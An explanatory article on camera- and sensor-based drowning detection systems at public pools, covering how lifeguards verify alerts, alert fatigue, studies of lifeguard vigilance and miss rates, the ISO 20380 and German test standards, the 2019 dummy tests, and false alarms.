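# Lifeguards and AI drowning alerts: verification, alert fatigue and trust

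## What happens when a detection system alerts a lifeguard?

A drowning detection system uses cameras or worn sensors and software to detect a swimmer who may be drowning and alert the pool's staff. The alert may be a vibration on a smartwatch, a message on a screen, a light or a siren. None of these systems rescues swimmers, so a lifeguard who receives an alert has to find the swimmer, judge whether the swimmer needs help and, if so, go in, all within seconds. Judging whether the swimmer needs help, either by eye or from an image, is called verification.

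Pools install detection systems because watching water is hard. The American Red Cross, in its *Red Cross Lifeguard Surveillance Guidelines*, asks lifeguards to scan their whole zone, from surface to bottom, within 30 seconds, and to keep scanning while on duty. A drowning person's mouth is usually underwater, so they seldom call out, and their arms press down on the surface rather than wave. Attention also declines when people watch for rare events for a long time, an effect known as the vigilance decrement.

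Glare makes the job even harder. In a Dutch slide presentation, *De AI-gedreven transformatie van toezichthouden*, Dicker and Marijs state that the water surface reflects more than 60% of the light at a lifeguard's low viewing angle from ten metres away, compared with less than 5% for a camera directly overhead. They also state that reflections and ripples hide over half the floor of a 25-metre pool from the lifeguard's position. Dicker works for Ocuma, which sells overhead cameras, so the comparison favours its product, but pool operators elsewhere complain of the same glare.

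### One alert, step by step

The software first has to find a person in the picture. *How do drowning detection systems identify water incidents?* (2022), a guide from the Water Incident Research Hub (WIRH), describes the basic method. The camera records how much light each point in its view reflects. The software groups neighbouring pixels of similar brightness into a mass, compares the mass with a model of the background water, and classifies it by size and shape as a swimmer or something else. Shadows commonly cause errors because a shadow on the pool floor can have the outline of a body. Some newer systems extract more detail. According to a notice to guests from Hamburg's pool operator, Bäderland (2024), the software used there locates joints and limbs and calculates each swimmer's position, including depth.

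The software then follows each swimmer over time. Ocuma's system reassesses every swimmer ten times a second. In Hong Kong, where the government plans its first tests for early 2027, the software will combine a swimmer's path, location and continuity of movement. *康文署擬推AI防遇溺系統* (2026), the government's news report, quotes an official who said that a swimmer sinking lower and lower while swimming, for example, would count as suspicious.

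The system alerts a lifeguard when the evidence crosses a threshold, often a length of time without movement. Royal Life Saving Australia's *SV20* (2023), a guideline for pool operators from the country's main pool-safety body, gives ten seconds motionless underwater as an example. Ihlau's *Wie Künstliche Intelligenz am Beckenrand Leben retten soll*, a report for the broadcaster ZDF, gives 15 seconds for the outdoor pool in Adendorf, in northern Germany. Cologne's pool operator, KölnBäder (2025), promises that its system will identify a danger within 30 seconds. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because Cologne's is the maximum time for detection and the others are times without movement.

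In Cologne, each shift has three smartwatches. When an alert comes in, they light up, sound and vibrate, and show a plan of the pool with the swimmer's approximate position. The watch in Adendorf also shows a live image, and Ocuma's shows a photograph. The Hong Kong design uses a siren and a display screen that marks the location, so both staff and bathers will hear the alert.

Dicker and Marijs write that a lifeguard who receives an alert should check with their own eyes whether the person has come back up, and help if not. In one real case, on 10 June 2025, a man had a medical episode and slipped under at an outdoor pool in Inglewood, a suburb of Perth. According to the City of Stirling's *Power of anti-drowning technology on display at Stirling Leisure*, the lifeguard on patrol, Cameron Menzies, had not seen the man go under and learned of it from a watch alert with the location and images.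 Before Menzies arrived, another swimmer in the same lane noticed the man and pulled him to the surface. Menzies carried him to the end of the pool, and he recovered fully. The alert brought Menzies there sooner, but it is less clear that it changed the outcome, since the other swimmer acted without it.

A lifeguard can also check an alert and miss the person in trouble. Smith and Moussalli (2025), in *AI technology gives swimming pool lifeguards an extra set of eyes*, a report for ABC News, describe a case from Sydney in which a person was trapped out of sight beneath a boom, a movable barrier across the pool. The lifeguard answered the alert, saw no one and walked away. After a second alert, the lifeguard returned, got into the water and pulled the person out. RJ Houston of Royal Life Saving Australia gave the account, and his organisation has a research partnership with the system's maker,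 the Israeli company Lynxight.

Last comes the record. In some systems the lifeguard's response, a dismissal or a rescue, goes back into the software and adjusts later detection. How much footage survives for anyone to review varies a great deal:

- Ocuma overwrites ordinary recordings after 48 hours but keeps clips of alerts and of system errors for up to seven years, to improve the software.
- Lynxight's privacy policy for Australia and New Zealand, as Banks (2026), in *From Brisbane to Brimbank*, reports, allows the company to move alert clips, including false alarms, to off-site storage. It generally deletes them within 30 days, but can keep a selection for up to five years.
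- KölnBäder, which also uses Lynxight, states that the system deletes all video after 60 seconds. Bäderland gives 15 seconds.

Keeping footage only briefly protects bathers' privacy, but a manager in Cologne or Hamburg who wants to know what set off yesterday's alert must rely on the lifeguard's memory.

### Cameras above, cameras below and sensors on the body

With a detection system, lifeguards must respond to alerts but don't have to keep watching a screen. Ordinary closed-circuit television gives no alerts, so it protects swimmers only while someone is watching the screen. Royal Life Saving Australia therefore requires pools that use such cameras for supervision to have a person trained to recognise an emergency at the monitor whenever the pool is open.

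Underwater cameras suit the late stage of drowning, when a body lies still on the bottom, but the time it takes to sink varies widely. The WIRH cites a 2013 study by Hunsucker and Davison in which the time to reach the bottom, in water 1.6 metres deep, ranged from 3 to 102 seconds. A system that waits for a body on the floor can therefore lose more than a minute and a half before its timer starts.

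Overhead cameras also cover the surface, and their software can respond to erratic movement or to a swimmer who stays upright in one place for too long. Vendors say this helps prevent drownings rather than only detect them. Dicker and Marijs, for instance, contrast Ocuma's early warnings with unnamed older systems that respond only after more than ten seconds of stillness underwater, when the person is already unconscious. But early signs are more ambiguous, and people treading water or standing still in the shallows cause false alerts. Cloudy water, shadows and turbulence degrade any camera's picture, and the WIRH recommends combining overhead and underwater views.

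Worn sensors do not depend on a clear view through the water. Some send a continuous radio signal that water blocks, and the system gives an alert when the signal has been absent for too long. News 12's *Headsets equipped with WAVE Drowning Detection Technology* (2026) describes a headset system that sounds an alarm throughout the pool after a swimmer has been underwater for more than 30 seconds. Other devices measure heart rate. Satellite positioning cannot distinguish a swimmer on the surface from one beneath it, and it locates the device rather than the wearer, so a swimmer whose band slips off is unprotected. Other systems use sonar or infrared.

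### How widely pools use the systems

No public register counts the installations, and the published totals are not quite consistent. Smith and Moussalli reported 120 public pools in Australia at the end of December 2025. In August 2026, Edwards reported about 100 facilities in *Inside the lifesaving AI technology that has already saved two Australians*. The later number may be lower because one facility can hold several pools. Brisbane announced a trial at two more pools that month. Inside Local Government reports in *Brisbane to trial new AI pool safety technology* that Lynxight alone is in more than 1,000 pools worldwide, and Ihlau reports that most of them are in Europe.

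German cities have adopted detection systems unevenly. In the state of Hesse, WNOZ's *Hightech gegen Ertrinken* reported in June 2026, an indoor pool in Wiesbaden has used detection software since 2020, and the Auebad in Kassel has run more than 20 cameras for about a year. Hanau, also in Hesse, uses none in its four municipal pools, citing the price and the effort of setting up a worthwhile system. Hamburg has gone furthest. Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Assistenz soll Rettungsschwimmer dabei unterstützen, Ertrinkende zu erkennen* (2026) describes a rollout of more than 260 cameras over 48 pools, costing about three million euros. Every public indoor pool in the city is due to have the system by the end of 2027. The death of a five-year-old girl after a swimming lesson three years earlier prompted the rollout. Nationally, only a fraction of pools have such systems, according to Christian Kuhn, head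 of the German bathing association, in SAT.1 REGIONAL's *KI im Schwimmbad*.

Fewer pools use these systems elsewhere. Ocuma's system was running in 15 Dutch pools by June 2026, according to *AI Lifeguard Saves Swimmer in North Brabant and Is Faster* (Swimmer's Daily, 2026). In the United States, the YMCA of Middle Tennessee piloted AngelEye, which combines underwater and above-water cameras, in late 2025 and is installing it at all 12 of its centres. Williamson Source reported that each site would test the system for up to 30 days before lifeguards build it into their procedures, and that only two other American organisations had adopted AngelEye before. *What is assistive lifeguard technology?* (The WIRH, 2022), updated in June 2023, estimated that more than 150 British pools had such systems.

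### Why a person has to check

Marco Vogt, a spokesman for the German lifesaving society DLRG, said in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI im Freibad hilft* that AI at a pool cannot rescue, resuscitate or calm people, and cannot make decisions or take responsibility.

Even with a rescue robot, someone would still have to decide when to send it. Cameras record position and movement, and drowning is only one of the reasons a swimmer might lie still underwater. Children hold their breath. Hong Kong officials mention older bathers who hook their feet over the pool edge to exercise and let their heads slide back into the water. One of Ocuma's demonstration images shows a teacher who triggered an alert by hiding on the pool floor while pupils swam overhead. Better tracking can reduce this ambiguity, but for some seconds a child who has blacked out while holding their breath may look exactly like one who is about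 to surface. The software can also wait longer before sending an alert, but that uses up the time the alert was supposed to save.

The pool operator Bäderland warns in its notice that people with limited mobility who stay still for a long time may set off alerts when they are in no danger. It says it prefers this to missing a real emergency, and that pool staff judge whether an emergency is real. Royal Life Saving Australia likewise treats detection systems as "a backup only" for lifeguards who fail to see or recognise an incident.

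### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, sorts any yes-or-no judgement about a rare event into four outcomes. The American Red Cross teaches these as outcomes of a lifeguard's own scanning. At a pool with a detection system, these outcomes apply first to the software and then to the person who verifies the alert.

| Outcome | Software | Lifeguard verifying an alert |
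|---|---|---|
| Hit | A swimmer lies unconscious on the bottom and the watch vibrates | The lifeguard recognises the emergency and goes in |
| Miss | A swimmer drowns and no alert comes | The lifeguard looks, sees no one through the glare and walks away |
| False alarm | A patch of glare sets off an alert | The lifeguard jumps in for a child who is holding their breath |
| Correct rejection | A swimmer rests at the wall and no alert comes | The lifeguard sees the child surface and dismisses the alert |

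In the Sydney case, the software detected an incident that the lifeguard at first missed. Lifeguards can also respond first. Banks reports that in the only rescue during a Monash Council trial in Melbourne, the lifeguard stepped in before the alert.

For the software, the false-alarm row covers two kinds of alert, and the difference matters to staff. A false alert comes from something other than the condition the system exists to detect, such as glare or a dark tile. A nuisance alert is technically correct but needs no rescue, like the one for the hidden teacher. Better image analysis can reduce false alerts, but many nuisance alerts would occur even if the analysis were perfect. Both kinds lower the predictive value, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be real emergencies. The detection rate is the share of emergencies, real or staged, that trigger an alert. A pool can have a high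 detection rate and a very low predictive value, especially where the base rate, the frequency of real emergencies, is tiny. Logan City Council in Queensland has logged more than 3,117 alerts and six rescues.

The Red Cross calls a miss much more serious than a false alarm, which is true of any single event. Over a season, though, false alarms may affect how staff treat the next alert. Researchers writing in The Conversation in January 2026 argued that how much alerts help depends on how well people can interpret, trust and act on them.

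Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, as when a lifeguard looks at the water because their watch vibrates. Reliance means being less vigilant while the system is silent, as when a lifeguard chats a little longer because the watch has not buzzed. Alert fatigue, which hospitals call alarm fatigue, is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many that needed no action. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions, so a lifeguard with calibrated trust would rely less on the cameras when low sun strikes the water.

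Some observers already worry that lifeguards will rely too heavily on detection systems. Paul Salmon, a professor at the University of the Sunshine Coast, asked in the ABC News report how pools would prevent this and stop lifeguards from losing their skill at spotting a drowning person. In Flensburg, in northern Germany, managers tell staff that the system only assists them and that they are still responsible for watching the pool. Royal Life Saving Australia has opened an online course, *Training in Drowning Detection Systems*, which teaches managers and lifeguards how to fit the technology into supervision and emergency response.

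## How often do lifeguards and detection systems miss a drowning swimmer?

A detection system adds safety when it detects an emergency that the lifeguard has missed. How often that happens depends on how often the lifeguard and the system each miss emergencies, and both rates are hard to measure at a working pool. Real emergencies are rare, and nobody records a miss when a swimmer gets into trouble and recovers unnoticed. Most of the evidence therefore comes from substitutes such as acted drownings on video, animated swimmers and dummies on the pool floor.

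Even an accurate count of deaths cannot alone show how often lifeguards miss a drowning swimmer, because calculating a miss rate also requires a count of the emergencies they caught in time. *Lifeguards: A Forgotten Aspect of Drowning Prevention* repeats an industry document's estimate of over 500 deaths a year at lifeguarded pools in the United States, but that estimate may not be reliable.

### Why drowning is easy to miss

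Lifeguards, like drivers, air traffic controllers and military operators, become worse at detecting things during long periods of watching, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *An expert-novice comparison of lifeguard specific vigilance performance* (Sharpe, Smith and colleagues, 2023) cites laboratory studies in which this decline began after 8 to 30 minutes. A lifeguard can spend up to 60 minutes watching the water without a break.

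Psychologists disagree about why attention lapses during continuous watching. Sharpe, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond certification*, describe one theory that watching uses up a limited supply of attention and another that monotony makes the mind disengage. Pool managers can expect smaller zones to help if the cause is overload, but if it is boredom, a lifeguard with a quiet zone is also at risk of losing attention.

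People also miss targets because they are rare, even in short tasks. Laxton and Crundall (2017), in *The effect of lifeguard experience upon the detection of drowning victims*, cite a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the trials, but 30% when they appeared in only 1%. The experiment used still images, whereas a pool is always moving, but drowning swimmers are, if anything, even rarer than those targets. The 16 experienced lifeguards in the 2025 study by Sharpe and colleagues had worked for an average of ten years, and had each rescued an average of slightly less than one swimmer who would otherwise have gone under.

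A drowning swimmer can also look like someone playing. Active drowning, in which the swimmer struggles upright to keep their mouth above water, resembles horseplay. Passive drowning, in which the swimmer has lost consciousness and sinks or floats face down, resembles a breath-holding game. The time available to spot a drowning also varies. In footage of 24 real drownings that the 2023 paper cites, the median time before the person disappeared was 90 seconds, but some disappeared within about six seconds.

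### What lifeguards detect on video

Laxton and Crundall showed 45 short clips to 30 lifeguards, who had about four years' experience on average, and to 30 people with no lifeguarding experience. In the clips, volunteers swam widths of a pool in groups of three, six or nine. In 30 of the clips, one swimmer acted out an active or passive drowning lasting about 11 seconds. Viewers pressed a key when they saw someone who needed help. Lifeguards detected 94.8% of the drownings and the other viewers 81.6%. Lifeguards were also almost a second faster, taking 3.6 seconds on average.

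This is close to a best case for lifeguards, because viewers knew they were looking for drownings and two-thirds of the clips contained one. Lifeguards also pressed the key in about a fifth of the clips with no drowning, so they were quick to suspect an emergency. The researchers excluded six clips in which many viewers responded too early. In the worst of them, over half of all viewers mistook a swimmer's unusually long underwater stroke for a drowning. The same stroke might well set off a nuisance alert from a detection system.

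Accuracy fell from 90.8% with three swimmers to 83.7% with six, then rose to 90.1% with nine. Laxton and Crundall suggest that viewers searched differently as the group grew, but they call the result unexpected and want to see it replicated. Even the largest group, nine swimmers, was small for a public pool.

Lifeguards missed far more drowning swimmers in a harder test. In *An exploration into the contributing cognitive skills of lifeguard visual search*, Laxton, Mackenzie and Crundall (2022) showed 30 lifeguards and 30 non-lifeguards footage of real rescues at a crowded American wave pool. The clips stopped an average of 2.8 seconds after the swimmer became visibly distressed. The picture then blurred, and viewers touched the place where they had seen someone in trouble. The lifeguards found 67% of the drowning swimmers and the non-lifeguards found 36%. These results don't estimate how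 often swimmers are missed at a real pool, because the researchers chose the ten clips that had separated the two groups most clearly in an earlier study, and a lifeguard on duty would have more than three seconds to look.

The same participants also judged three-second videos that showed one swimmer alone in the centre of the screen. This task resembles verifying an alert from an image on a watch, although the experiment involved no alerts. Lifeguards recognised 83.3% of the drowning swimmers, and non-lifeguards recognised 73.0%. Lifeguards who did well at this task also tended to do well with the crowded clips. Lifeguards were also better than non-lifeguards at following moving balls on a screen, but that skill did not predict who would find the drowning swimmers.

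Laxton and colleagues conclude that lifeguards' main advantage is in recognising a drowning person once they look at one. If so, an alert that directs a lifeguard's eyes to the right spot makes good use of that skill. But the lifeguards still failed to recognise one in six of the drowning swimmers shown on their own. Laxton and Crundall also describe an earlier experiment with animated beach scenes, in which 12 of 69 lifeguards looked at the part of the screen where a swimmer was disappearing, and only seven of those 12 noticed.

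### Longer watches and larger crowds

Short clips cannot show a vigilance decrement, which is a decline in detection over time, so in their 2023 study Sharpe and colleagues had 30 people watch nine animations, each an hour long, on nine consecutive days. Ten were experienced lifeguards, ten were novice lifeguards with three months' experience or less, and ten had never been lifeguards. Every five minutes, or 11 times per animation, a swimmer stopped treading water and sank without struggling. In the table, the lower figure in each range is for swimmers who took 10 seconds to sink, and the higher is for those who took 90.

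| Swimmers in view | Experienced lifeguards | Novice lifeguards | Non-lifeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74–87% detected | 65–75% | 64–73% |
| 32 | 37–56% | 5–22% | 5–20% |
| 48 | 15–35% | 1–8% | 2–5% |

Novices did no better than people with no training, so a certificate alone gave no measurable advantage in this task. Detection fell over the hour in every group, although experienced lifeguards maintained their performance longer. In *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, Sharpe and Smith (2024) also found a decline at every level of experience, along with changes in how often and how long people fixed their eyes on one place.

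The participants' ratings support the overload theory for crowded pools. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated mental demand at an average of 36 with 16 swimmers and 95 with 48. But the experienced lifeguards rated the 16-swimmer task at about 10 or less and still missed between 13% and 26% of the drownings, so high workload cannot be the only cause.

The results for 48 swimmers probably overstate how often a lifeguard would miss a drowning swimmer in a real crowd. The animated figures showed no distress before they sank, and they resurfaced after ten seconds, so viewers had little time to notice them. A real body stays where it is, other swimmers may notice it, and a pool with 48 swimmers may have more than one lifeguard.

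To test whether animation itself distorts the results, Sharpe and colleagues filmed a matching scene for their 2025 study. Sixteen people swam in a real pool for half an hour, and every five minutes a trained lifeguard among them lay face down and motionless for 30 seconds. Viewers detected an average of 3.5 of the six simulated drownings in the film and 3.9 in the animated version, and their performance declined in both. Across the two versions, 16 lifeguards with more than eight years' experience detected an average of 4.69 of six, missing about 22%, while 16 non-lifeguards detected 2.72.

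Their second experiment shows that practice can lower this figure. They divided 48 less experienced lifeguards into three equal groups:

- One group watched animated drownings online for half an hour a week over four weeks. Participants wrote down where and when each drowning happened, and the trainer replayed the ones they had missed. The trainer gave no advice on what to look for.
- Another group practised a general memory exercise for the same length of time.
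- The third group had no training.

In the filmed test after the practice, the first group detected an average of 5.25 of six drownings, compared with 3.19 for the memory group and 3.50 for the untrained group. The nine lifeguards from the first group who returned two weeks later still averaged 5.00. Detection still fell during the half-hour, so the practice did not remove the vigilance decrement. The practice and the test also used the same kind of silent, passive drowning, so the benefit may not carry over to struggling swimmers or a noisy pool.

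This matters to anyone buying a detection system because the human miss rate can change with practice. A total of two hours of practice brought these lifeguards above the average of the experienced ones in the first experiment. Ordinary training has plenty of room for such practice. Laxton and Crundall counted six pages on scanning and observation in Britain's 214-page manual for pool lifeguards.

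### Can a lifeguard scan the whole pool every ten seconds?

Many lifeguards learn the 10:20 rule, which requires them to scan their zone in 10 seconds and be able to reach any swimmer in it within another 20. The manual for Britain's main pool lifeguard qualification included the rule until July 2023. Smith, Obine and colleagues found no peer-reviewed research that supported the rule, so they tested the 10-second scan in *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards* (2025).

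In one study, 25 working lifeguards watched two half-hour videos of a pool with about 35 people in it while their eye movements were recorded. Six water-safety experts had agreed on 35 hazards in one video and 45 in the other. Most were events such as unsafe diving or near collisions, and only two in each video were acted drownings. Lifeguards detected 53% of the hazards when told to scan every ten seconds and 50% when they scanned naturally, a difference too small to be meaningful. Individual results ranged from 16% to 100%.

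None of the lifeguards could keep scanning the whole pool every ten seconds. Even under instruction, they looked at all three thirds of it in only 42% of the ten-second periods. Lifeguards may still notice movement in parts of the pool they aren't looking at directly, but this helps little when a body is motionless. A camera doesn't have this weakness because it covers the same area continuously.

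Lifeguards' detection declined less over time in this study than in the drowning tests. It fell by nine percentage points between the middle and last thirds of the hazards when they followed the ten-second instruction, and did not fall measurably when they scanned naturally. Events occurred more than once a minute, which may have kept the lifeguards engaged and limited the decline.

### Hidden manikins at working pools

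People in all these experiments knew they were being tested. In 2001, the American aquatic safety company Ellis and Associates tested lifeguards without their knowledge. According to Water Safety Guy, a lifeguarding blog, the company ran more than 500 such tests at 90 pools and waterparks. Staff placed a manikin underwater during a normal shift and filmed the response.

Brener and Oostman published the results in 2002. According to Laxton and Crundall's summary, more than 90% of the lifeguards failed to notice the manikin within 10 seconds, and only 43% noticed it within 30 seconds. After three minutes, 14% had still not seen it. Those who noticed it took an average of one minute and 14 seconds.

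These results are much worse than those from the video studies, and they may be closer to how lifeguards normally perform. But Poseidon Technologies, a maker of detection systems, commissioned the tests, and Brener worked for the company. Water Safety Guy's *Lifeguard Red-Shirt Drills Can Give False Results* calls the results far from scientific. The blog objects, among other things, that a test object appears without warning, so a lifeguard may or may not notice it during a sweep. A real swimmer is usually visible before sinking, which gives an attentive lifeguard a chance to notice that someone is weak or has disappeared. The method also favours the sponsor's product, because an underwater camera system is designed to detect a still object on the pool floor.

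### How the standards test a detection system

ISO 20380, an international standard first published in 2017, sets out how to test camera systems in public pools. *Drowning Detection Systems*, a report by the sports industry body ukactive on research that Sport England funded in 2019, summarises the standard and also covers a German guideline, DGfdB R 94.15, from June 2019. The details below apply to those editions, and later ones may differ.

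The standard defines a detection as the recognition of a stationary solid mass, such as a person or object, that stays fully underwater at the bottom of the pool. A system can therefore pass without ever detecting a swimmer who is struggling at the surface. The test has two parts:

1. A person stands still for 40 seconds at each of five points in water less than 1.5 metres deep. The system fails if it gives an alert at more than two of them.
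2. Testers divide the pool into a grid and lay a dummy on the floor in the centre of each square. The dummy is 65 to 100 centimetres long, weighs 4 to 10 kilograms and wears a woman's dark swimsuit. Testers start a stopwatch when it stops moving and record when the alert comes.

A system's set-off time, the delay before it gives an alert, must be no longer than 15 seconds. An alert counts only if it comes within two seconds of that time. To pass, the system must detect the dummy in at least 80% of the squares. The standard also limits false alarms to an average of five a day.

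The pass mark allows a system to miss a motionless dummy in one square out of five, in an empty pool with clear water and artificial light. If the misses are random, a swimmer has the same chance of detection anywhere in the pool, but if they come from blind spots, a swimmer who sinks in one may not trigger an alert, however good the overall score. The supplier has to give the pool a drawing of the areas the cameras cover, and staff are supposed to know it. Staff can also switch off detection in part of the pool temporarily, for example during a rescue drill, and they will get no alerts from that area until detection switches back on.

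The German guideline is stricter than ISO in most respects. It emphasises tests with swimmers in the water and requires a detection rate of 90%. Testers can use a man, a woman or a dummy with movable limbs, in swimwear that contrasts as little as possible with the floor or wall. When five to eight people take part in the non-detection test, even one alert means failure. However, the guideline allows more time for an alert than ISO does. The guideline's reasons are that software may need longer to analyse a busy pool, that shorter limits can cause more false alarms, and that the extra time does not worsen the victim's prognosis. ukactive gives no evidence for the last claim.

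### The 2019 dummy tests

ukactive tested four systems, each at a different 25-metre pool in 2019. Three of the pools had underwater cameras and one had only overhead cameras. The researchers first ran the ISO detection test in empty water and then a shorter version with at least ten people swimming. They repeated both with a smaller, more lifelike dummy, modelled on a child of about eight.

| Test | Positions tested | Alert within 2 seconds of set-off time | Alert within 15 seconds | Alert within 30 seconds |
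|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO dummy, empty pool | 192 | 46% | 70% | 84% |
| ISO dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 36% | 41% | 82% |
| Lifelike dummy, empty pool | 192 | 48% | 69% | 85% |
| Lifelike dummy, swimmers present | 96 | 22% | 33% | 66% |

The 46% in the first row is far below the ISO pass mark of 80%, but many of the failures were early alerts. The alert came within the permitted two seconds at 89 positions and two to five seconds early at another 51. ISO counts those 51 as failures, although a lifeguard would probably welcome the earlier alert. Human timing also added some error because a tester had to judge when the dummy had stopped moving. One company that tests systems against the standard had already stopped applying the two-second limit for that reason.

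The 30-second column is a better guide to real misses. With the ISO dummy in an empty pool, 31 of 192 positions produced no alert within 30 seconds. Detection rates varied widely between pools, from 62% to 100%. ukactive had told manufacturers that it would not publish results for individual systems, so buyers could not tell from the report which system performed best.

With swimmers in the water, the problem was mainly late alerts. The ISO dummy set off an alert within 30 seconds at 78 of 96 positions, almost the same share as before, but only 39 of those alerts came within 15 seconds. Only two were early by two to five seconds, while 22 were late by that much. Early alerts explain much of the poor score in empty pools but almost none of it in pools with swimmers.

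The lifelike dummy was no harder to detect in empty water, but with swimmers present, the systems missed it at about a third of positions. This result is the most relevant to a busy pool because it combines a child-sized body with other people moving in the water. It is also the least certain, because the researchers tested only 24 positions at each pool.

In the ukactive tests, researchers used a lifelike dummy with dark or light skin and dark or light trunks. With swimmers present, the systems detected the dark dummy in dark trunks in 92% of tests and the light dummy in light trunks in only 46%. All four pools had white floors, so low contrast could plausibly explain the difference. But in empty pools the light dummy in light trunks scored highest, and ukactive concluded that skin tone and swimwear were not significant factors. There were too few tests to settle the question. The test of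 skin tone was also crude, because the researchers could not find a dark-skinned dummy for sale and covered a light one in dark clothing.

The systems were less reliable in corners. With swimmers present, they detected the ISO dummy in 9 of 16 corner tests and the lifelike dummy in 25 of 64. The report's percentages do not match these counts. The ISO test does not include corners, so a system can pass without being tested there. Detection was also lower where the floor sloped from the shallow end to the deep end.

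These results are seven years old, and pools cannot use them to judge a system on sale today. Software has improved since, and the report's market survey did not include Lynxight or Ocuma. But any pool can run its own checks under the conditions identified in the tests: a small body, a busy session, a corner and a slope.

ISO requires a full test every six months and a daily test with the dummy at one random position, but pools may not always do them. At some of the pools ukactive visited, staff could not remember anyone carrying out the full test. The researchers also planned to analyse pools' stored test results, but found too few to do so.

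### Why a high accuracy figure says little

Academic papers on drowning detection often report much better results than the dummy tests. *Advances in Machine Learning Paradigms for Reliable Swimming Pool Drowning Detection* (Chepkorir, Orowe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published between 2019 and 2025. Seventeen reported accuracy, which averaged 90.9% and ranged from 72% to 100%. The 100% came from a single small study of radio tags.

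Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, including correct judgements that nobody is drowning. When drownings are rare, nearly all correct judgements are of that kind. If ten out of 10,000 clips showed a drowning, software that never gave an alert would be 99.9% accurate but would miss all ten.

Even with more drownings in the test, the same accuracy can describe very different systems. Take 1,000 clips, of which 100 show a drowning, and two systems that each make 91 mistakes. Both are 90.9% accurate:

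| | Drownings detected | Drownings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 of 100 | 91 | 0 |
| System B | 100 of 100 | 0 | 91 |

A pool needs to know a system's detection rate, which computer scientists call recall, and its predictive value, which they call precision. Of the 30 studies, only 10 reported recall, 11 reported precision, and one reported latency, the delay before the software produces a result. Latency matters because a late alert may be little better than none.

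The way researchers tested their software was a bigger problem. Chepkorir and colleagues found that only one of the 30 studies had validated its system in real operation. None tested its software on a second, independent set of data, so the results may depend on the pool, camera and swimmers used. All the data were private, so other researchers cannot check the results. Twenty-four studies did not make clear whether the drownings were real, acted or computer-generated. Fewer than a tenth of the 30 dealt with glare, crowding or swimmers who block the camera's view.

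The reviewers rated 29 of the 30 studies at high risk of bias. They used a checklist designed for medical prediction models, which they admit was not made for camera software, but the faults they describe would matter under any checklist. The review covers published research, so its 90.9% does not show how well or badly the systems sold to pools perform.

### Counting misses at working pools

Incident records could in principle provide the detection rate that laboratory studies can't, but they mostly record successes. For example, ukactive's report cites Poseidon's claim to have detected and prevented 30 drownings, but a detection rate also requires the number of emergencies that produced no alert. According to ukactive, British pools in 2019 had no standard way to report incidents involving detection systems and no agreed definition of an incident. Most of the available figures came from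 manufacturers. Logan City's totals can't provide a detection rate either, because they don't cover rescues that began without an alert.

A lifeguard's quick response can also hide a system's misses. If the lifeguard steps in before the system's set time for triggering an alert has passed, as in the Monash trial, nobody can know whether the system would have sent one. A pool that wants to measure its system therefore has to log every rescue, with or without an alert, and how long the swimmer had been in trouble. Collecting enough cases might still take years, so staged tests during normal sessions are the more practical way to find blind spots.

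In 2018 guidance that ukactive summarises, Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns operators not to assume that a system can detect every possible drowning unless the manufacturer guarantees it.

A detection system that misses some drownings can still prevent deaths if it catches ones the lifeguard misses. Experienced lifeguards missed 22% of drownings in the 2025 tests, and the 2019 systems missed the lifelike dummy among swimmers at 34% of positions. As an illustration, if these failures were unrelated, both would miss the same swimmer about 7% of the time. The real figure could be higher because some conditions make detection harder for both. Crowds lowered the performance of lifeguards and cameras, and cloudy water can hide a body from either. Underwater cameras should help most where surface glare blocks only the lifeguard's view. The calculation also assumes that lifeguards watch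 as closely with a system installed as without one.

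## How many alerts are false, and why can they not all be removed?

Detection systems also send alerts when nobody needs rescuing. These may be false alerts, such as one set off by a dark tile, or nuisance alerts, such as one set off by a child holding their breath.

### What sets off the alerts

In ukactive's 2019 survey, 540 lifeguards said they had worked with a detection system. The causes of false alarms they named included pool tiles, glare and lighting, people standing still, slow swimmers and dark skin tones.

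Most of these causes follow from how the software works. A system that detects bodies on the bottom looks for a solid mass that stays in one place. A dark lane line never moves, so if ripples or changing light make part of it stand out from the background, the software can mistake it for a body. One lifeguard complained that black lines on the pool floor set off several more alerts after staff had cancelled the first. Glare and shadows are harder to predict because they move with the sun, so a camera that works well in the morning may give false alerts in the afternoon.

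A person standing in shallow water has most of their body below the surface and may hardly move for a minute. Three of the pools that ukactive visited were shallow enough for ISO's standing-still test. Their systems gave no alerts at 15 positions in empty water and one alert at 15 positions with other people swimming. That is a good result, but hundreds of people may stand still in the shallow end on a busy day.

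With slow swimmers, it is hard to decide how little movement should count as no movement. Software that ignores small movements may give an alert for someone doing gentle exercises, but software that treats every small movement as a sign of life may miss a drowning person whose body is rocked by the water.

The survey doesn't show whether swimmers with dark skin really set off more false alerts, because ukactive did not count false alerts by skin tone. It is plausible that they do at pools with white floors, where dark skin stands out more from the background.

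Overhead systems that look for early signs of distress can also give false alerts. Lynxight (2026) lists floats and lane ropes as causes, and acknowledges that horseplay and breath-holding practice can resemble the early stage of drowning. Crowds make detection harder because splashing blurs the outline of a body and swimmers hide one another from the camera.

Bathers may also set off alerts on purpose. Dicker (2025), in *Het einde van verdrinkingen in openbare zwembaden*, writes that a rival system warns the public as well as the staff, so people can make a game of setting it off. Dicker is promoting Ocuma's silent watch alerts, but children do seem likely to set off a siren for fun.

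### Which alerts count as false?

ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2017), the text of ISO 20380, defines a false alarm as one that comes from anything other than a detection. Any person or object lying still on the bottom counts as a detection, whether or not anyone is in danger. Alerts for a sunken towel or a child holding their breath on the bottom for 20 seconds are therefore correct detections and are left out of the false-alarm figure, although a lifeguard has to check both.

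ISO is also drafting a second standard, ISO 20288, for systems that detect trouble before a body comes to rest on the bottom. The draft, ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2026), describes three behaviours that such a system must recognise:

- **Submersion with struggle:** a swimmer moves up and down in roughly one place, and their head goes under at least three times in 45 seconds, for a total of at least 20 seconds.
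- **Submersion without struggle:** a swimmer stays under for 30 seconds and moves less than four metres sideways.
- **Inactivity at the surface:** a swimmer floats face down for 45 seconds without apparent movement.

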